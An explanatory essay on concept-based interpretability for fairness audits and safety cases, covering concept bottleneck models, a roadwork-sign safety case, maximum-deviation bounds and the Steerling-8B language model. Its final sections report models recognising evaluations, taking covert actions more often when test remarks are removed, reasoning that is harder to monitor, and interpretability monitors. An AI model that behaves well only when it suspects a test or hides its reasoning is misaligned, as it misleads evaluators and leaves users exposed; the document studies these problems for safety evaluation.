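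Concept vectors can fail in a similar way when the examples come mainly from one population. Suppose reddening changes a layer's two activations by (1, 0) on light skin and by (0.6, 0.8) on dark skin. An auditor who collects examples only from light skin gets the concept vector (1, 0). If the gradient of the disease score is (0, 1), the directional derivative is zero, and the auditor concludes that the model ignores reddening. That is true for patients with light skin, but reddening raises the score by 0.8 for patients with dark skin. Testing the concept on images of dark skin would not fix this, because the vector came only from examples of light skin.

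Popoola and Sheppard propose a general standard for fair explanations. People who are alike in everything relevant to the task should receive the same explanations, whatever their group:

P(E | X = x, A = a) = P(E | X = x, A = b).

Here E is the explanation, X the relevant features and A the sensitive attribute. The lender that treats debt differently in two groups fails this test. But someone must first decide which features are relevant. If sex is medically relevant, as in the blood test, it belongs in X, and men and women may properly receive different explanations.

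The same explanation can be more useful to some people than to others. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for the equal ability of all groups to understand explanations and act on them, and they find no existing measure of it. A job applicant who learns that she lacks a certificate can take a course, but she can't undo a career break that counted against her. If women are told more often that a career break counted against them, they get less practical benefit from the same policy of openness.

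The choice of concepts also involves social judgements. Tong and Kagal treated hijabs as gendered and surgical caps as neutral when they decided which saliency maps showed bias. The gendered vocabulary in the biography study included "dance", "art" and "engineering" because they are strongly correlated with gender, although each may also be relevant to a person's job. The lending and biography studies both used only two genders, and an audit limited to "male" and "female" doesn't show how a model treats non-binary people.

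Finally, developers can make an explanation look better than the model deserves.

### What outcome measures leave out

Outcome measures avoid many of these problems, and people can use them without much training. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing four fairness measures for a system that suggests vacancies. The data were artificial, with biases the researchers had planted. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, even though the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 43%.

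Defenders of explanations reply that such measures show that a gap exists but not where it comes from. For example, Verheyden and colleagues had to add a separate diagram to the dashboard, showing how attributes such as gender, work experience and employment gaps were related, to help users look for causes. In their survey of claims about explanation and fairness, Deck and colleagues quote researchers who use explanations to summarise which features a model may be using to discriminate, as well as critics who found that LIME, a popular explanation method, could not detect problems in the data behind the model.

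Each side is right, but about different models. For the hiring model, the outcome statistics show only that it shortlists 45% of men and 30% of women. An auditor who knows that the model uses the concept "career break" can check the applicants without one. Among them, the model shortlists half of the men and half of the women, so the rule about breaks accounts for the entire gap. The employer can then ask whether it needs the rule, and what would happen if it ignored breaks shorter than two years.

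The knee model's list of concepts does not reveal a problem, because "narrowed joint" is what a radiologist would look for. But the bottleneck design lets an auditor compare each predicted concept with doctors' labels, separately for men and women, and the auditor can then discover that the model misses narrowing in women's knees. An ordinary network with the same error rates would not show which visual sign it was missing.

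This check needs concept labels for enough women, and a group that is scarce in the training data is often scarce in the auditing dataset too. If the dataset contains only 20 women with narrowed joints and the model detects the narrowing in 14 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from roughly 50% to 90%. The auditor could not tell whether the model was worse for women or had missed a few more X-rays by chance.

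## What concept transparency adds to a safety case

In safety-critical engineering, developers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They start with a main claim, such as "this sign classifier meets its safety requirements on motorways", and divide it into smaller claims until each one depends on a test result, an inspection or an explicit assumption. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires a safety case. Even a reliable explanation of a model's concepts does not settle whether anyone should use the model, but it helps the safety case if it supports one of the claims better than an ordinary test would.

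### A safety case for roadwork signs

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built part of a safety case around a concept bottleneck model. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. Their example is a system that hands control back to the driver when it recognises a roadwork sign on a motorway, so the dangerous error is missing a sign.

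They want to narrow what engineers call the semantic gap, the difference between what developers intend and what their specification states. This is a form of the incompleteness argument, since nobody can define a roadwork sign pixel by pixel. Their argument has five steps:

1. State the requirement that the system must detect roadwork signs.
2. Turn it into two measurable requirements. The model must recognise a large enough share of roadwork signs (recall), and a large enough share of its roadwork reports must be correct (precision).
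3. Describe the sign by its concepts, which are a white background, a red border, a triangular shape and a construction-site symbol. Require sufficient recall for each of the four.
4. Set rules for the model in use. For example, it must predict exactly one main colour and one shape for every sign, and the system can flag any prediction that breaks a rule.
5. When the model makes an error, count how many concepts it got wrong and find out which ones.

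They tested this on a public collection of German traffic signs, with 43 kinds of sign and 43 concepts. To prevent information leakage, they converted every concept value to yes or no before the model computed its answer.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The specification describes each sign well enough | Each kind of sign has its own combination of concepts | Whether the list leaves out a useful difference |
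| The model recognises roadwork signs | The best concept model missed one | How many misses are acceptable, since the requirements leave the threshold open |
| It does so through the right concepts | All concepts and the answer were correct for 12,288 of 12,630 test pictures | Whether the model recognises each concept separately |
| The system can detect faults in use | The rules would flag a misread "priority road" sign | What share of faults the rules would catch |

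The concept layer also made the model less accurate. Over 50 training runs, the concept model averaged 97.3% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network, so it made nearly three times as many errors. Its recall for roadwork signs was about two percentage points lower. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the yes-or-no values and expect further tuning to reduce it. Until then, a safety case would have to explain why the concept model is safer because it is more readable, even though it misses more signs.

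### What the missed sign reveals

The best concept model misclassified only one roadwork sign. It detected the white background, the red border and the triangle, but not the symbol. Those three concepts alone define a "yield" sign, so the model classified it as one. With an ordinary network, the developers would have seen only the wrong answer. Here they also know that the model needs to get better at recognising the symbol.

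The rules would not have caught this error, because they permit a white triangle with a red border and no symbol. The number of wrong concepts is also a poor guide to how dangerous an error is. The model got only one concept wrong when it missed the roadwork sign, but seven when it mistook an ice warning for "keep right".

The concept list has only one concept for triangles, although German yield signs point down and roadwork signs point up. Splitting that concept in two would give the model another way to tell the signs apart. It would also allow a rule that a triangle pointing up must contain a symbol, which might have caught the error. An engineer can find this gap by reading the concept list, which an ordinary network doesn't have.

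The evidence that the model uses the right concepts is weaker than it looks. Whenever all the concepts were correct, so was the answer, which Costa de Araujo and colleagues treat as evidence of coherence between concepts and answers. But each kind of sign has one fixed combination of concepts, so the final part of the model only needs to memorise 43 combinations to achieve this.

The result doesn't show how the concept predictor identifies concepts in a picture. Every picture of a roadwork sign has the same concept labels, so, as with the bird species, the predictor may get every concept right just by recognising the whole sign. The mistake with the ice warning is consistent with this, because the model replaced one sign's full set of concepts with another's. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that correlated concepts make it hard to know what the model has learned, and that the concept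 predictor can still be considered a black box. A more direct test would be to change the border's colour in the pictures and check whether the model still predicts "red border".

The safety case also relies on the assumptions that another component will find the sign in the camera's view and that the driver will take over in time. The approach may be hard to extend to pedestrians, because the concepts that define a pedestrian are much harder to list than those that define a road sign.

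### Measuring the largest departure from a trusted model

Test pictures cannot show what a model will do with inputs that nobody collected. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose a measure that covers every input in a chosen set. The maximum deviation is the largest difference between the output of the model under assessment, f, and that of a trusted reference model, f₀:

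maximum deviation = max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x)).

D measures the difference between two outputs. C, the certification set, should contain every input the model could receive, however unlikely. The reference could be a credit score that lenders have used for decades, or the approved version of a medical device that its maker wants to update.

Suppose a lender trusts a rule based only on whether debt payments exceed half of an applicant's income. A new model's output depends only on whether the applicant requested preapproval. The table gives the approval probability each one computes.

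| Applicant | Trusted rule | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower debt, preapproval requested | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Lower debt, no request | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Higher debt, preapproval requested | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Higher debt, no request | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The maximum deviation is 0.8, and four subtractions are enough to establish this for every possible applicant.

The calculation is easy because both models are decision trees, which sort inputs into groups and give everyone in a group the same output. A tree with 8 groups and one with 50 have at most 400 overlaps to check. The calculation is also manageable for an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. If ten features with 20 possible values each can vary independently, finding each feature's highest and lowest contribution means checking 200 values instead of about 10 trillion combinations.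 When the reference is a tree, the calculation repeats this for each of the tree's groups.

Wei and colleagues can compute upper and lower limits on the maximum deviation for models that combine many trees. If either model is a black box, the only general approach is to try inputs and look for large differences, which gives weaker guarantees. They left neural networks to future work. Existing methods for verifying a network usually examine one model at a time and consider only small changes around known inputs.

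### A bound compared with an explanation

An explanation helps a person judge a model's reasons, but the person still has to notice what is wrong with them. A search for the maximum deviation finds where a model disagrees most with a reference model, even if no one suspected a problem there. Wei and colleagues ran this search on US mortgage data, with a small decision tree as the reference and an additive model as its possible replacement. The additive model's approval probability exceeded the tree's by the most for applicants whose debt payments were above 52% of income but who had requested preapproval. Someone reading charts of the additive model's features would have seen the large weight on preapproval, but might not have considered its effect on heavily indebted applicants.

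A person still has to decide which model is right. The largest differences in the other direction came from a group of applicants to whom the tree gave the same approval probability, 0.652. The new model gave much lower probabilities to the riskiest applicants in that group, and an expert might well prefer that. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate rather than proof of danger.

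A small deviation from the reference model is reassuring only if the reference model is safe. If the old lending rule discriminates against women, a new model that stays close to it will discriminate in much the same way. Wei and colleagues also warn that someone could choose a reference model that hides a problem. If the certification set includes impossible inputs, the result may overstate the risk.

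A post-hoc explanation does not solve the problem of bounding a black box's deviation from the reference. If a surrogate stands in for the black box and the deviation measure D obeys the triangle inequality, the black box's maximum deviation from the reference is at most its maximum deviation from the surrogate plus the surrogate's maximum deviation from the reference. The surrogate's deviation from the reference may be easy to calculate. But Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees a limit on how far the black box can be from the surrogate, and high average agreement between the two does not guarantee one.

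A concept bottleneck allows a partial bound on how far a model can depart from a trusted formula. The knee model in the earlier example computes 1.2 × (bone spurs) + 0.9 × (narrowed joint) − 1.0. Suppose doctors trust a formula that gives both concepts a weight of 1.0 and subtracts 1.0. The difference is 0.2 × (bone spurs) − 0.1 × (narrowed joint), so if both values lie between 0 and 1, the two scores cannot differ by more than 0.2. This holds for any X-ray. But if the concept predictor mistakes a hospital tag for bone spurs, both formulas use the same wrong value and agree closely on a wrong diagnosis. The bound covers only the step from concepts to answer, so the claim that the model reads the image correctly still depends on tests.

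### Language models with built-in concepts

No list of concepts covers everything a language model may write about. Concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore combine named concepts with unnamed ones that the model learns by itself. Guide Labs used this idea in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works. Julius Adebayo, who also led the experiments with planted hospital tags, is a coauthor of the paper.

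Just before Steerling outputs a word, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of named concepts, discovered concepts and a remainder. Each candidate word's score is a weighted sum of that state, so it divides exactly into the same three parts. For example, a score of 5.0 might consist of 3.5 from named concepts, 1.2 from discovered concepts and 0.3 from the remainder. If one named concept contributes 2.0, removing it at this stage lowers the score to exactly 3.0.

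For a safety case, a concept's exact contribution is better evidence than an estimate made after training. But even when the contribution is exact, the concept's name may not cover all the information it carries. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender, a form of leakage. They also state that their design does not make the whole model understandable. Most of the network comes before the concept layer, and the sum of the contributions does not explain why that part activated a concept.

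*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, raises the concern that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts do not cause its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this concern, because the concepts' contributions do enter the score, but it does not show that the concepts mean what their labels suggest.

Guide Labs produced the labels by having a language model tag nearly 44 million passages, grouping the tags into concepts, and training a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. Another language model judged this labelling on new passages and gave it an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5. Only about 38 of the 33,732 labels refer to demographic groups and about 8 to alignment, so an auditor checking for bias or dangerous behaviour would depend on very few of them.

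Adding the concept layer made performance slightly worse, but the gap did not grow as Madsen and colleagues increased the computing power used in training. This result is useful because a growing gap would rule out the design for large models. Guide Labs' shorter summary, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other small models trained with about 2 to 16 times as much computing power averaged 57.8%. Steerling outscored two models that used about twice as much, but a third, LLaDA 8B, scored 61.8%, so the summary's claim that Steerling is ahead of models with comparable training budgets is only partly true.

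The claims about safety and fairness go further than these measurements. In its February 2026 release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs claims that adjusting concepts can replace thousands of safety training examples. To support this claim in a safety case, developers would have to compare the adjusted model with a safety-trained one on the same harmful requests, and check that the adjustment does not block harmless ones.

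In June 2026 the company opened Clarity, a chat platform based on Steerling, to invited users, who can see which concepts contributed to each part of a reply and can strengthen or suppress them. In an example from *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026), the model describes a computer scientist in male terms. After the user suppresses the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description becomes gender-neutral. Plant and Guo conclude that people can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring.

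The demonstration shows that suppressing a concept can change the wording of a reply, but it includes no hiring decisions, so it cannot show whether they would become fairer. To find out, an employer would need to test Clarity with matched résumés, as Karvonen and Marks tested other models, with the concept both active and suppressed.

### Checking whether a model recognises a test

Claims about the largest language models increasingly concern what a model might do when it believes nobody is checking. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to carry out assessments "complementing our safety cases", as the commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, which it calls subversion:

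- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- The models have not attempted it when OpenAI used them internally.
- Evaluators would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about strong tests is hard to support if a model can tell when it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for signs of this using a method described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). One copy of the model learns to turn activations into a written description, and another learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activations close to the originals. Unlike TCAV, the method can describe concepts that the investigator did not name in advance.

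In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. Descriptions of its activations, however, included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations. In most of the 16, it almost never wrote that it was being tested.

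This makes the refusal weaker evidence of how the model would behave outside a test, although it does not show that the model would have used blackmail. There is separate evidence that recognising a test can affect behaviour. The Decoder reports that, in a study of other models by OpenAI and Apollo Research, the models took covert actions more often when researchers removed remarks about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and less often when researchers added such remarks.

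Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 test scenarios as tests and behaves well in all of those, but misbehaves in 3 of the other 100. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.3%. If the model rarely mistakes real use for a test, 3% is the better estimate of what users will face. To make this correction, an evaluator needs to know which scenarios the model recognised as tests, and the model's written reasoning may not reveal that.

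The descriptions can be wrong too. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward true or readable descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. They also found that AI agents given the tool did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using baseline methods. The agents' findings in that experiment could be checked against a known answer, which is not available in an audit of a new model.

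### How far developers trust these tools

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

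One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective at catching problems. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found the model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

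Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But according to Lindsey, the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A safety case can therefore use such a monitor only to support claims that already have other evidence.

How much concept transparency supports a safety case depends on which failures it catches. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's outputs misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions. If a second monitor that reads the model's internal concepts catches half of those 10, only 5 get through. If it catches only the 90 that the output monitor already catches, it adds nothing, despite its high overall detection rate. Developers would have to test it on the harmful actions that their other monitors miss.
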